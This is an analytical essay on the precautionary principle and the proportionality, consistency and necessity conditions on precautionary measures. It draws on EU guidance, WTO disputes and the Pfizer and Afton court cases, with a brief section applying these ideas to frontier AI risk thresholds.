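# Proportionality, consistency and efficiency requirements on precautionary measures

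## Precautionary measures and the limits placed on them

The precautionary principle is a rule for public decisions. In its simplest form, it holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious threat does not excuse inaction. Governments began to write it into environmental agreements in the 1980s and have since applied it to food safety, farming and public health. A precautionary measure is a step that an authority takes under this principle against a threat whose existence or size is still in doubt. Examples include public warnings and total bans.

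An authority that acts before the evidence is complete may burden people needlessly or do more harm than the threat would have done. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore looked for conditions that a precautionary measure should meet. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, proposed one set of conditions in a policy paper, the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000, "the Communication"). The philosopher Daniel Steel developed another in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* while defending the principle against a charge of incoherence.

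### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is among the most quoted statements of the precautionary principle. Under it, states should take a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This wording limits the rule to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. An official can therefore still argue for delay because the damage would be slight or the measure too expensive, but not merely because proof is lacking.

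The other standard wording is more demanding. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought together 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It drops the words "serious" and "cost-effective", puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and addresses companies, communities and individuals as well as states. It also sets a limit by calling on decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

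The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats Rio as the weaker claim because it only rules out an excuse for not acting, and Wingspread as the stronger because it puts more emphasis on taking measures. Critics of the principle have an argument against each.

### Incoherent or trivial

Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the combined argument against the weak and strong readings of the precautionary principle. On the weak reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. Critics reply that this is true but useless, since no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before taking precautions. On the strong reading, any scientifically plausible and serious hazard requires a precaution. But regulations carry risks too, so the strong principle can forbid the same regulation it requires.

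The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of the second charge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his target was a principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Every course of action poses some possible risk, so the principle forbids every option, including regulating and doing nothing.

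Steel illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Per Sandin. Doctors give antibiotics to surgical patients as a precaution against infection, but routine prescription also helps resistant bacteria to evolve. The rule "stop any practice that may plausibly cause serious harm to health" therefore forbids both prescribing the drugs and withholding them.

Defenders have offered several replies, one of which is that Sunstein attacked a straw man. The economist Alan Randall, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the objection tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most formulations mention severe dangers, and in the historical cases that defenders cite, these risks were typically far from equal. This is a fair answer to the extreme version of the objection, though it fits Rio better than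 Wingspread, which applies to any threat of harm. It is a weaker answer in hard cases, where the remedy itself carries a grave threat.

Steel goes through further replies and finds most of them wanting:

- Some authors add a minimum threshold of evidence below which the principle stays silent. The contradiction returns as soon as the harms of the precaution also pass the threshold.
- Sandin's own suggestion is that context fixes which danger counts, so that in the operating theatre only infection matters. Steel sees no justification for a decision that leaves plausible and significant harms out of view.
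- Others appeal to the moral idea that a duty not to do harm outweighs a duty to do good. But enacting a regulation is itself an action. The weightier duty would then tell against the regulator, and the case for regulating would rest on the lighter one.
- The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert catastrophe and costs next to nothing, and every alternative may end in catastrophe. That version is coherent, but critics can say that nobody needed a principle to settle such a case.

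A last reply is that precaution need not mean a ban, because the response should be in proportion to the threat. Steel thinks proportionality is the right idea to pursue but needs a more exact definition before it can answer the objection. Even a mild measure can have side effects bad enough that the principle would recommend against it.

The charge of triviality seems the weaker half of the dilemma, because regulators have not always accepted that missing proof is no excuse for inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where regulators disregarded the chance of lung disease because no causal link had been proven. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Steel adds that even the weak principle excludes something, since it counts against using a decision procedure that requires numerical probabilities when there are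 none and the procedure would stall. The charge of incoherence is harder to answer, and it is the main philosophical reason why a precautionary principle needs limits on the measures it can justify.

### Why the Commission wrote its guidelines

The Commission, by contrast, came to the subject through consumer politics and trade. European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle, April 2000* (2000) recounts that during the 1990s the European Union invoked precaution over British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, imports of cattle treated with growth hormones, and genetically modified crops. Each time, an opponent could ask whether a government was protecting its citizens or its farmers. Sir Leon Brittan, then the European trade commissioner, told a World Trade Organization (WTO) symposium in March 1999 that he accepted precaution as legitimate but saw dangers in an undefined,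 "general, open-ended" principle.

A month later the Council, where the ministers of the member states meet, adopted a resolution asking the Commission for clear and effective guidelines. The Communication dates the resolution to 13 April 1999, and a British minister's answer in Hansard (1999) confirms that the Council unanimously adopted a resolution on consumer policy that day. But the official Spanish text, the Council of the European Union's *Resolución del Consejo sobre la política de consumidores en la Comunidad* (1999), is dated 28 June. Officials had already drafted guidelines, with a definition and six principles, at the request of Commissioner Emma Bonino. The *1998 Annual Report* of DG XXIV, the Commission's consumer policy department, lists this draft under the date 17 October 1998.

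Provisional safety measures are meant for times when scientific information is incomplete, but as Romano Prodi, the Commission's new president, said in October 1999, "scientific information is always incomplete". Someone therefore had to specify how much concern is enough to start a measure and how much knowledge is enough to end it.

Trade law raised the same question. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement), measures must normally rest on scientific principles and adequate evidence, but Article 5.7 lets a member act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. The European Commission wanted to keep that freedom and each WTO member's right to set its own level of protection, and to show that Europe would not abuse either. Its press release, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), describes the guidelines as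 a safeguard against using precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism". Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration had already stated that environmental trade measures should not be disguised restrictions on trade. Some of the Commission's conditions, especially non-discrimination, are easiest to understand against this background.

### The decision to act and the choice of measure

Section 5 of the European Commission's Communication separates the decision whether to act from the decision how to act, which arguments about precaution tend to confuse. The decision whether to act arises once someone has identified a potentially harmful effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to settle the risk. The Commission regards this decision as political because it depends on how much risk a society finds acceptable, and doing nothing can be a legitimate choice. The chosen level of protection is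 the amount of remaining risk that a political authority has decided to accept.

An authority that decides to act on a threat must also choose a measure. It can fund research, inform the public, issue a recommendation or pass a binding law. Someone may therefore agree that a threat calls for action but reject the proposed law. Most of the conditions on precautionary measures concern this kind of disagreement.

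The Commission also distinguishes the precautionary principle from the caution scientists use in assessing risk. Toxicologists include a safety factor for uncertainty when they estimate a safe daily intake. Officials apply the precautionary principle when they decide how to manage the risk. If they overlook this distinction, they may allow for the same uncertainty twice.

The two decisions overlap. Under the Commission's approach, an authority considers the likely consequences of inaction when deciding whether to act, and again when comparing the measure's benefits and costs. An official who overestimates those consequences will make the same mistake in both decisions.

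For the measure itself the Communication sets out five general conditions, which EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the official summary, lists in the same way:

- **Proportionality:** fit the measure to the chosen level of protection, and do not aim at zero risk.
- **Non-discrimination:** treat comparable situations alike and different ones differently, unless there are objective grounds for doing otherwise.
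- **Consistency with comparable measures:** stay close in scope and nature to measures already taken in equivalent areas where all the scientific data are available.
- **Examination of benefits and costs:** compare action with inaction, over the short and the long term, and not in money alone.
- **Review:** re-examine the measure as scientific knowledge develops.

The Communication's summary adds a sixth requirement, that measures should be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The main text treats this separately, as a question of the burden of proof. The Commission does not go as far as the Wingspread group. It accepts that a law may put the burden on the producer, as the rules for medicines and pesticides already did, but refuses to make that a general rule.

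The European Commission states that the five conditions apply to all risk management, not only to precautionary measures, and that reliance on the precautionary principle is "no excuse for derogating" from them. A regulator therefore cannot use uncertainty to avoid the conditions, and a critic cannot present them as extra requirements for precautionary measures. However, the Commission asks for the conditions to be met "wherever possible", and they were designed for situations in which a complete risk assessment is available. Precautionary measures are taken without one, so some of the conditions will be hard to apply.

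The Communication is guidance. The Commission writes that it does not modify the treaties or existing legislation and is not the final statement on the subject. The treaty of the time prescribed the precautionary principle only once, for the environment, and did not define it, so decision-makers and ultimately the courts had to work out the details. The Council later endorsed the "broad lines" of the Communication in a resolution reproduced in Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 7860*. The resolution states more explicitly than the Communication that, among measures that protect health or the environment equally well, authorities should choose the one that restricts trade least.

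The Commission was considering the environment and human, animal and plant health, not artificial intelligence. But the conditions are meant for risk management in general, so they can also be applied to AI rules. Doing so requires three more terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Laws define frontier developers by training compute, revenue or both.

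### Steel's three components

Steel builds the precautionary principle from three parts. The first, which he calls the meta-precautionary principle, is that scientific uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. It excludes decision rules under which uncertainty can prevent action, but does not determine whether a regulator should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water.

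The second part is a rule with a knowledge condition (how strong the evidence must be), a harm condition (how grave the harm must be) and a recommended precaution. Filling in all three gives what Steel calls a version of the precautionary principle. One version is "If an activity might possibly lead to irreversible harm, ban it." Another is "If there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, substitute an alternative where feasible," which requires stronger evidence and recommends a milder precaution. Steel holds that no single version is correct and that the circumstances help to decide which one to use.

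Proportionality is the third part, and Steel divides it into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution not also recommend against it. This is Steel's reply to the charge that the principle is incoherent. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement. Consistency can rule out a great deal, and Steel gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend preemptive war in that situation, the principle cannot justify it.

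The Commission and Steel use the word "consistency" differently. The Commission compares a measure with other measures, while Steel compares it with the rule that produced it. Suppose a regulator bans an insecticide on early evidence that it kills bees, having banned a close chemical relative years before on full evidence. The new ban meets the Commission's condition because it resembles the old one. But suppose farmers will predictably switch to a substitute, and the evidence against the substitute is just as strong and the harm just as grave. The rule that justified the ban then also recommends against it, so the ban fails Steel's requirement. A measure can also pass Steel's test easily but be so new that there is no comparable measure to use for the Commission's comparison.

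## Proportional to the chosen level of protection or to the size of the risk

The European Commission judges whether a measure is proportionate by comparing it with the chosen level of protection. Steel, in his rough first statement of the idea, compares it with the threat instead, so that the more plausible and severe the threat, the more aggressive the precaution should be. He quotes a similar view from the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who reviewed the many wordings of the precautionary principle in international law and held that responses "ought to correspond to the perceived dimensions of the risks involved".

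The two comparisons often give similar answers, because the larger a risk is, the more an authority usually has to reduce it to reach its chosen level of protection. The answers differ when the risk is small but the chosen level is very strict.

### Flowers, a fungus and two verdicts

Suppose an island state has decided to accept no more than one outbreak of imported plant disease every 1,000 years. A trader wants to bring in cut flowers that may carry a fungus. Plant scientists disagree about whether the fungus survives the voyage. Their best guess is one outbreak every 200 years, which would destroy about €2 million of greenhouse crops before growers got rid of it. Spot checks at the port would reduce the expected rate to one outbreak every 400 years. Three weeks of quarantine would reduce it to one every 2,000 years, but few people would buy cut flowers that old.

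Under the Commission's standard, the state should choose quarantine. The Commission wants measures that can achieve the chosen level of protection and are not disproportionate to it, and spot checks would not achieve that level. By the standard of Trouwborst and Steel, quarantine looks far out of proportion to the risk. The expected loss is €10,000 a year, the evidence is doubtful, growers can repair the damage, and quarantine would end the trade. Spot checks, or just a warning to growers, would be about right.

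The second standard can also justify stronger measures than the first. Under the first standard, a state that accepts one outbreak in 50 years has no reason to do anything about the flowers. If it defines its level only by the number of outbreaks, it would also have no reason to act on a fungus that struck every 200 years and wiped out its main food crop. Under the second standard, the fungus would be a far graver threat.

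Proportionality to the chosen level of protection does not by itself rule out giving up a trade to save €10,000 a year. Someone might object that no sensible government would do this, but that objection falls under a separate Commission condition, the examination of benefits and costs.

Trade law is closer to the Commission's position here. The Commission recounts that, in the dispute over growth hormones in beef, the WTO's Appellate Body (its highest tribunal for trade disputes) rejected a lower panel's view that a risk assessment must be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk. In principle, then, even a very small risk can support a restriction if the importing state's chosen level of protection is strict enough.

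### How an authority sets the level

Scientists can estimate how many people a given dose of a chemical would harm, but measurement cannot settle whether that number is tolerable. That depends on what people value and what they would give up to lower the number. This is why the Commission calls judging what risk is acceptable "an eminently political responsibility". It also asks for a transparent procedure that involves interested parties as early as possible.

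The policy analyst René von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, adds that each state may set its level of protection higher or lower than its neighbours, according to its economic situation and priorities. Invoking precaution changes what a government may do to defend its existing level while the science is unsettled, but does not make that level stricter.

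The EU treaty calls for a "high" level of protection, which, von Schomberg notes, need not be the highest technically possible. He finds that authorities hardly ever define the level in numbers, and he thinks that doing so is not feasible when the uncertainty is significant.

Regulators then have to decide case by case what the word means. In 1994 the Dutch advisory committee on genetic modification assessed a herbicide-resistant oilseed rape. As von Schomberg reads its advice, the committee used the natural situation as its benchmark and considered an impact acceptable if nature could counterbalance it. What this seemingly uncontroversial benchmark allowed changed as biologists learned more about nature. They had generally believed that gene flow was not a natural phenomenon, but later found that it occurs in nature under some conditions, which made an unacceptable effect acceptable. Other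 possible benchmarks included the impact of conventional farming and compatibility with sustainable farming. Von Schomberg attributes conflicts between European scientific committees to the choice among these benchmarks, and hardly at all to disagreement about the probability of major damage.

### Zero risk and total bans

The Commission rules out zero risk as an aim because it rarely exists. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) points to a further reason in its discussion of the Wingspread statement. The statement sets no upper limit on what people must do, and one can nearly always imagine another measure that would make harm a little less likely or a little less bad. Turner and Hartzell ask how much precaution is too much. An authority that aims at zero risk cannot answer, since almost every restriction leaves some risk, which is grounds for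 another restriction. If the authority instead accepts a level of risk above zero, precaution goes too far when it imposes further burdens to push the remaining risk below that level.

The Commission says that a total ban may be a disproportionate response to a potential risk in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others. If treating the product, limiting exposure or tightening controls would achieve the chosen level of protection, a ban is more than that level requires. But officials need to know something about the risk to use these milder measures. They cannot set a sensible exposure limit without some idea of the dose at which harm begins, or prescribe a treatment for a contaminant that nobody has identified. The Commission warns that an incomplete risk assessment may greatly reduce the options. A ban is proportionate to the chosen level when it is the only option that officials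 can expect to achieve it.

Weaker evidence can therefore lead to a stricter measure under the Commission's standard, because a ban may be the only option left. Under Trouwborst and Steel's standard, it calls for a milder measure, other things being equal, because it makes the threat less plausible.

The Commission also warns against considering only immediate risks, where proportionality is easier to judge. Some effects appear ten or twenty years after exposure, or in a later generation, but officials can reduce them only at the time of exposure. A drastic measure today can therefore be proportionate even if the damage would not appear for decades.

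Von Schomberg hesitates over bans because a categorical ban may stop people from learning about the product, a reason the Commission does not give. He still accepts bans in individual cases and cites the EU's withdrawal of certain antibiotics from animal feed, which a European court upheld.

In 2024 the United Kingdom closed the English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to sandeel fishing amid concerns, according to World Fishing's *UK upholds sandeel fishing ban*, that stocks were becoming too low. The European Union took the matter to arbitration. According to the press release in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Case No. 2024-45* (2025), the tribunal rejected the claim that the closures lacked a basis in the best available scientific advice. It also rejected the proportionality claim against the Scottish closure, but upheld the one against the English closure because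 of a "failure to have regard to the principle of applying a proportionate measure". World Fishing places the English fault in the decision-making process. On that reading, a government can lose a proportionality claim because of how it reached its decision, whether or not the ban itself was too great a burden on the fishing fleet.

### Choosing a level to fit the measure

If the same authority chooses the level and the measure, it seems able to fit one to the other. Written out, the circularity objection has four premises:

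1. A measure is proportionate if it achieves the chosen level of protection and does not go beyond it.
2. The authority that takes the measure also chooses the level.
3. Apart from the exclusion of zero risk, no rule tells the authority how strict a level it may choose.
4. For every measure there is some level that it achieves and does not go beyond.

The authority can therefore make any measure proportionate by choosing a level of protection that matches it. An island official who wants to shield local growers from foreign flowers only has to announce that the state tolerates no more than one outbreak in 2,000 years.

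The fourth premise is too strong. If a milder measure would protect the island just as well as quarantine, quarantine is excessive at every level of protection, because the milder measure meets any level that quarantine meets. The same goes for a useless measure, since doing nothing works equally well. So the objection applies only to measures that have no milder equivalent. There are still many of these, especially total bans, because often nothing else removes as much risk.

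The third premise is nearly true. The word "high" in the treaty rules out lax levels of protection but not strict ones. Judges will add little further restriction. According to the Commission's description of the case law, where EU institutions have broad discretion, the Court checks only whether they made a manifest error, misused their powers or manifestly exceeded that discretion.

An authority can be required to set its level of protection before it chooses a measure. In a dispute over Australian restrictions on imported salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the level is an objective and the measure an instrument for attaining it, so the choice of level "logically precedes" the choice of measure. A panel may not simply infer the level from the measure, because that would assume that the measure always achieves the level. The Appellate Body also found that states have an implicit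 duty to determine their level. They may express it in words rather than numbers, but not so vaguely that the rule against needless trade restrictions cannot be applied.

The level of protection has to precede the measure only logically, so a government can decide both at the same time with the measure already in mind. Nor does the level have to be very precise. Australia had described its level as "very conservative" and aimed at reducing risk to "very low levels", though not to zero. The Appellate Body thought this precise enough, although several quite different import rules could fit that description. When a state gives no level, or one that is too vague, a panel may infer it from the measure actually applied. The Appellate Body allowed this so that states could not escape their obligations by staying silent, but a measure can hardly exceed a level of protection inferred from it.

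The demand that a state apply its chosen level of protection consistently across cases has more force. If the island tolerates only one flower-borne outbreak in 2,000 years, it must explain why it tolerates one every 300 years from imported seed. A strict level is easy to maintain while it burdens a single foreign trader, but harder once the state must apply it to everything comparable. Von Schomberg relies on the Commission's conditions of non-discrimination and consistency with comparable measures to impose this demand, because the EU's own level is so loosely defined. Australia lost on this point because it had been laxer about other fish that posed comparable risks.

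The reply works only where there are comparable cases, and a new kind of hazard may have none. Levels of protection can also change for good reasons. Von Schomberg expects authorities to redefine them as knowledge grows, and outsiders can't always tell whether a government has learned something or is changing the level to justify a measure it favours. The objection seems right if proportionality to the chosen level is the only requirement. It is much weaker where an authority regulates many similar risks in public and is held to its earlier choices.

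### No measuring rod

Trouwborst and Steel's standard avoids the circularity because officials do not choose how dangerous a fungus is. However, they may not know the size of the danger, which is a problem for the standard.

Von Schomberg thinks ordinary risk management is enough when scientists know the effects of a product and can put probabilities on them, and reserves the precautionary principle for cases with more uncertainty. With antibiotics in animal feed, scientists knew the harmful effect but had not established the causal link. With genetically modified crops, even the scope of the possible effects was unknown. Biotechnologists predicted those effects by analogy with conventional plant breeding, and ecologists by analogy with species introduced into new environments, some of which had become pests. Von Schomberg found both analogies plausible and expected the dispute to take decades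 to resolve. A regulator required to match the response to the size of the risk would first have to choose between the two analogies.

Severity raises a similar problem. When some people called the spread of modified genes into the environment unacceptable, others asked why it mattered. Von Schomberg concludes that words such as "serious" and "significant" only start a new argument about how serious or significant. He thinks effects should be judged only against the chosen level of protection, and count as adverse if they breach it. If he is right, we cannot judge whether a measure is proportional to the size of the risk without a chosen level of protection. That may be true for the spread of modified genes, but it is too strong as a general claim, because people can tell that a famine is worse than a lost greenhouse crop without an official level of protection.

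Someone with rough estimates of both plausibility and severity still has to combine them, for example to rank a catastrophe with almost no evidence behind it against a moderate harm with good evidence. People often feel that graver harm should lower the standard of evidence, but von Schomberg replies that this is a value choice that needs its own justification. Turner and Hartzell find the same problem in the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted the "prophecy of doom" to be given more weight than the prophecy of bliss but did not say how much more.

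A defender of proportionality can rank threats without quantifying them. If the evidence for two threats is equally good, the graver one should not get the weaker response. This rule prevents some arbitrary decisions, but it does not determine how strict the response to the mildest threats should be. A regulator who bans mild threats for one year and grave ones for ten follows the rule, even if both bans are too long.

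Turner and Hartzell consider a more familiar fix, requiring the most cost-effective precautions available. They call "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration a "fudge word". Someone facing a risky activity can abstain from it, make harm less likely, reduce the amount of harm, or arrange in advance to repair the damage. In the island example, this might mean refusing the flowers, treating them, separating the greenhouses so that a fungus cannot spread, or setting up a compensation fund. Judging which is most cost-effective requires knowing how the fungus travels and what it does once it arrives. The less evidence a precautionary principle requires before it applies, the less anyone will know about which remedy works. Turner and Hartzell suspect that the principle is plausible only while it stays vague.

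Their argument also weakens the case for using a chosen level of protection to decide when precaution becomes excessive. This works only if somebody can tell when the remaining risk has reached that level. That was easy in the flower example because it included numbers. In the salmon dispute, Australia had a chosen level, but its risk report had not evaluated how well the different import rules would reduce disease. The WTO's Appellate Body therefore could not say whether any of the alternatives would achieve that level.

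### Acceptable risk from AI

The probability of a catastrophe from AI is hard to estimate because there is no long accident record, and it is hard to check whether a chosen level of protection is reasonable because there are few comparable hazards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims at a "high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. It uses the same adjective as the treaty and attaches no figure to it for catastrophic risk.

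Developers do much of the work of setting the level of protection. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable. Developers may also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models define their own criteria for accepting large-scale risks, mainly as measurable tiers of model capability. They must justify these criteria, and they commit not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

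In 2000 the Commission described this judgment as political. When a company makes the judgment, the circularity objection is that it might choose a level of protection lax enough to justify a release, whereas a government might choose one strict enough to justify a restriction it already wanted. Stating the criteria before testing a model gives some protection against this, and a measurable tier is more precise than "very conservative". Keeping the level consistent across cases is harder when each company writes its own criteria, because two companies may expose the same public to different amounts of risk.

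Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered numerical limits on risk, or risk thresholds, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). One such limit might be that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They find risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much. Regulators would still depend on the same unreliable estimates as companies.

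## Suitability, necessity and the least restrictive measure

Several measures may reach the same level of protection, yet some burden people far more than others. EU law examines the choice between them in three steps. Suitability means that a measure can contribute to its aim. Necessity means that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. Balancing, also called proportionality in the strict sense, means that the burdens of a measure are not excessive compared with what it achieves. The Court of Justice set out all three requirements in one sentence of *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), a ruling on a fuel additive. It stated that measures must be appropriate and necessary, that an authority must choose the least onerous when several measures are appropriate, and that the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

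Suppose a city bans night flights so that residents can sleep. The ban is suitable if aircraft noise wakes people up. It is unnecessary if a rule allowing only quiet aircraft would let them sleep just as well. Even if no other rule works, the ban can still fail the balancing test, for example if it helps three households and bankrupts the airport. The city can apply all three tests with some confidence because engineers can measure noise. A precautionary measure has to pass the same tests without such measurements.

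### The three steps under uncertainty

Uncertainty makes the suitability requirement easy to satisfy. An authority cannot show that a measure will reduce harm if nobody knows whether there is any harm to reduce, so judges ask whether the measure would help if the threat were real. The Court of Justice accepted a limit on the fuel additive as suitable because it would reduce the quantity of a substance that might damage health. Almost any cut in exposure would pass this test. The requirement still excludes measures aimed at the wrong cause. In the island example, quarantining flowers will not help if the fungus arrives on the wind.

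Balancing the benefit of a precautionary measure against the losses it causes is lopsided, because a company can count its lost sales, while the benefit may be anything from nothing to the prevention of a disaster. The result depends on how much weight poorly evidenced possibilities deserve, and there is no agreed rule for deciding that.

Scientific uncertainty affects the necessity test most because the test compares the effects of two measures when nobody has measured either. Suppose toxicologists suspect that a food colouring damages the liver above a certain daily dose. That dose might be anywhere between 1 and 20 milligrams, or the colouring might be harmless. The regulator bans it. The manufacturer proposes a limit of 5 milligrams a day instead, which would keep the product on sale. The limit works as well as the ban if damage begins at 12 milligrams, but not if it begins at 3. The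 ban therefore protects people at least as well as the limit in every case, and better in some.

If the manufacturer must prove that its 5-milligram limit is as effective as the regulator's 1-milligram limit, it will lose, because it would need to know the harmful dose. Any other limit above 1 milligram would fail for the same reason. If the regulator must prove that the 5-milligram limit is less effective, it will lose, because it cannot show that damage begins below 5 milligrams. But it cannot show that damage begins below 15 milligrams either, so a 15-milligram limit would have to replace the 5-milligram one. Since the colouring may be harmless, the regulator cannot even show that doing nothing would be worse. The outcome therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, and could be anything from a total ban to no measure at all.

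### Who carries the doubt

Those who favour the regulator can argue that requiring it to prove a less restrictive measure inadequate brings back the need to prove harm, which the precautionary principle was meant to remove. To prove that a 5-milligram limit is too lax, for example, the regulator would have to prove that the colouring is harmful at 5 milligrams or less.

The manufacturer also usually knows more about its product and can pay for studies. The possible mistakes are unequal too, since a company can resume sales after an unnecessary ban but nobody can undo liver failure. This last argument is weaker when the product is a medicine or the company will not survive the ban.

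On the other side, if every doubt counts against the less restrictive alternative, the necessity requirement has almost no content. A ban removes at least as much of the suspected risk as any milder rule for the same product, so a regulator could prefer the milder rule only when the science was settled. That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's guidelines, under which officials should consider less restrictive options such as provisional limits, recommendations for the groups at risk and safer substitutes. It would be odd to require officials to look for such options and then let them reject every one for lack of proof. The regulator also chose the measure, so it should be able to explain why it rejected the others, while a company cannot easily test a rule that nobody has tried.

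Both sides can appeal to incentives, because a regulator or manufacturer that wins whenever evidence is missing has little reason to collect any.

It seems better to divide the burden between the company and the authority. The company would name a workable alternative and give some evidence that it reaches the chosen level of protection. The authority would then have to give reasons for doubting that alternative. If real doubt remained, the authority would get the benefit of it, because that is the purpose of a precautionary principle. The manufacturer of the colouring might still lose, but the authority could not win just by pointing out that the science was uncertain.

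### An antibiotic in animal feed

European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed up growth. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people. According to the case note *Precautionary principle*, the Council withdrew its authorisation for four such additives on 17 December 1998, including virginiamycin, made by Pfizer.

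Pfizer challenged the ban in the Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two main courts, with the support of Spanish associations of pig and cattle farmers. It also asked the court to suspend the ban until the judgment. A judge refused in 1999 because, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thought nobody could rule out a transfer of resistance to humans. If that happened, doctors might lose a whole family of medicines against certain bacteria.

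The scientific advice did not clearly support a ban. The EU's own committee on animal nutrition had concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer accused the institutions of demanding zero risk and argued that they should have waited for more research.

In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that a precautionary measure could not rest on a hypothesis that nobody had checked scientifically, but that the institutions did not have to prove the risk was real. They could depart from their committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court also described cost-benefit analysis as one expression of proportionality. It found no manifest error, and Times Higher Education's *T-13/99, Pfizer Animal Health SA v Council of the European Union* (2002) records that it dismissed the action.

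Waiting for research was a milder measure than a ban but was unlikely to be as effective, because farmers would have gone on using the drug in the meantime and resistance is hard to reverse once it has spread. This conclusion does not require knowing whether resistance passes from animals to people. An alternative that cut exposure sharply, such as allowing the drug for only a few kinds of animal, would have raised the harder problem seen with the food colouring.

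According to the case note, the judges left the institutions some discretion but reviewed their decision thoroughly enough to prevent abuse of the precautionary principle. The requirement to answer the committee's scientific arguments with scientific arguments supports that description, because an authority cannot meet it just by declaring that it prefers to be careful.

### A fuel additive

MMT is a manganese compound that raises the octane level of unleaded petrol and protects the valves of cars that run on lead replacement petrol. EU law first restricted it in a 2009 directive, which limited manganese to 6 milligrams per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Filling stations also had to label fuel that contained metallic additives. Afton Chemical, which makes MMT, challenged the British government's plan to implement the directive, and the High Court asked the Court of Justice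 whether the rules were valid.

The evidence was limited. No public or independent body had assessed the health effects of MMT, and industry studies reached very different conclusions depending on whether car makers or MMT producers had carried them out. The Parliament and the Council cited 2004 research by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a 2006 declaration against adding organic manganese compounds to fuel, and a 2008 report for car makers' associations in Canada.

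Afton had asked the institutions for their evidence in December 2008, but the documents it received contained no scientific information about the risks of MMT. The judges replied that the studies were public and concluded that nobody could say the institutions had failed to take them into account. This is a weak inference, because legislators can ignore public documents. The parliamentary workshop on MMT in April 2008, at which the committee heard Afton, is better evidence that the institutions had considered the matter.

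The judges had on record a Commission proposal with neither a ban nor a limit, and a parliamentary committee's call for a complete ban from 2010, which did not state its scientific basis. The directive instead set limits, which Afton argued amounted to a ban in practice. Afton also complained that the limits had no scientific basis and that nobody had examined the drawbacks for older vehicles.

The Court of Justice upheld the limits. It gave three main reasons why they were necessary: the risks to health and engines, the difficulty of developing test methods, and the temporary nature of the limits, which legislators could revise once such methods existed. These reasons support some restriction, but the judges did not ask whether a milder limit of, say, 10 milligrams would have protected people equally well. They held that more precise information for setting the limit could not exist because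 the nature of the harm was uncertain. The doubt about milder limits therefore counted against Afton.

The directive's preamble treated future doubt the same way, stating that the limits should rise only if someone demonstrated that higher doses caused no adverse effects. It did not specify who had to demonstrate this, but the directive required the Commission to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012. Producers had to comply with the limits while the doubt lasted, and a public body was responsible for reducing it. This is fairer than leaving producers to disprove a suspicion that nobody else is investigating.

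At the balancing step, the judges asked whether legislators had tried to strike some balance between health and the producers' interests. They pointed out that the limits were tightened gradually and could be revised. They also noted that Afton sold very little MMT in the EU and that Germany had already banned it in fuel. They counted the uncertainty about the damage in favour of the limits and found them not manifestly disproportionate.

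Under the Court's formula, judges can strike down a measure in such a field only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. Much of the deference to legislators comes from the word "manifestly". Taken literally, the formula tests only suitability, even though the Court had just listed all three requirements. The judges also allowed legislators some discretion over the basic facts. They therefore deferred to the legislators both on the uncertain facts about MMT and on whether the response to that uncertainty was appropriate.

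Judges have good reason to defer on the science and the acceptable level of risk, because they are not toxicologists and voters cannot remove them if they accept too much risk. These reasons apply less to whether officials compared the alternatives, which a judge can check from the file. The Court required the institutions to show that they had taken all relevant factors into account. If it had applied this duty strictly to milder limits, it could have asked for reasons without choosing a figure itself.

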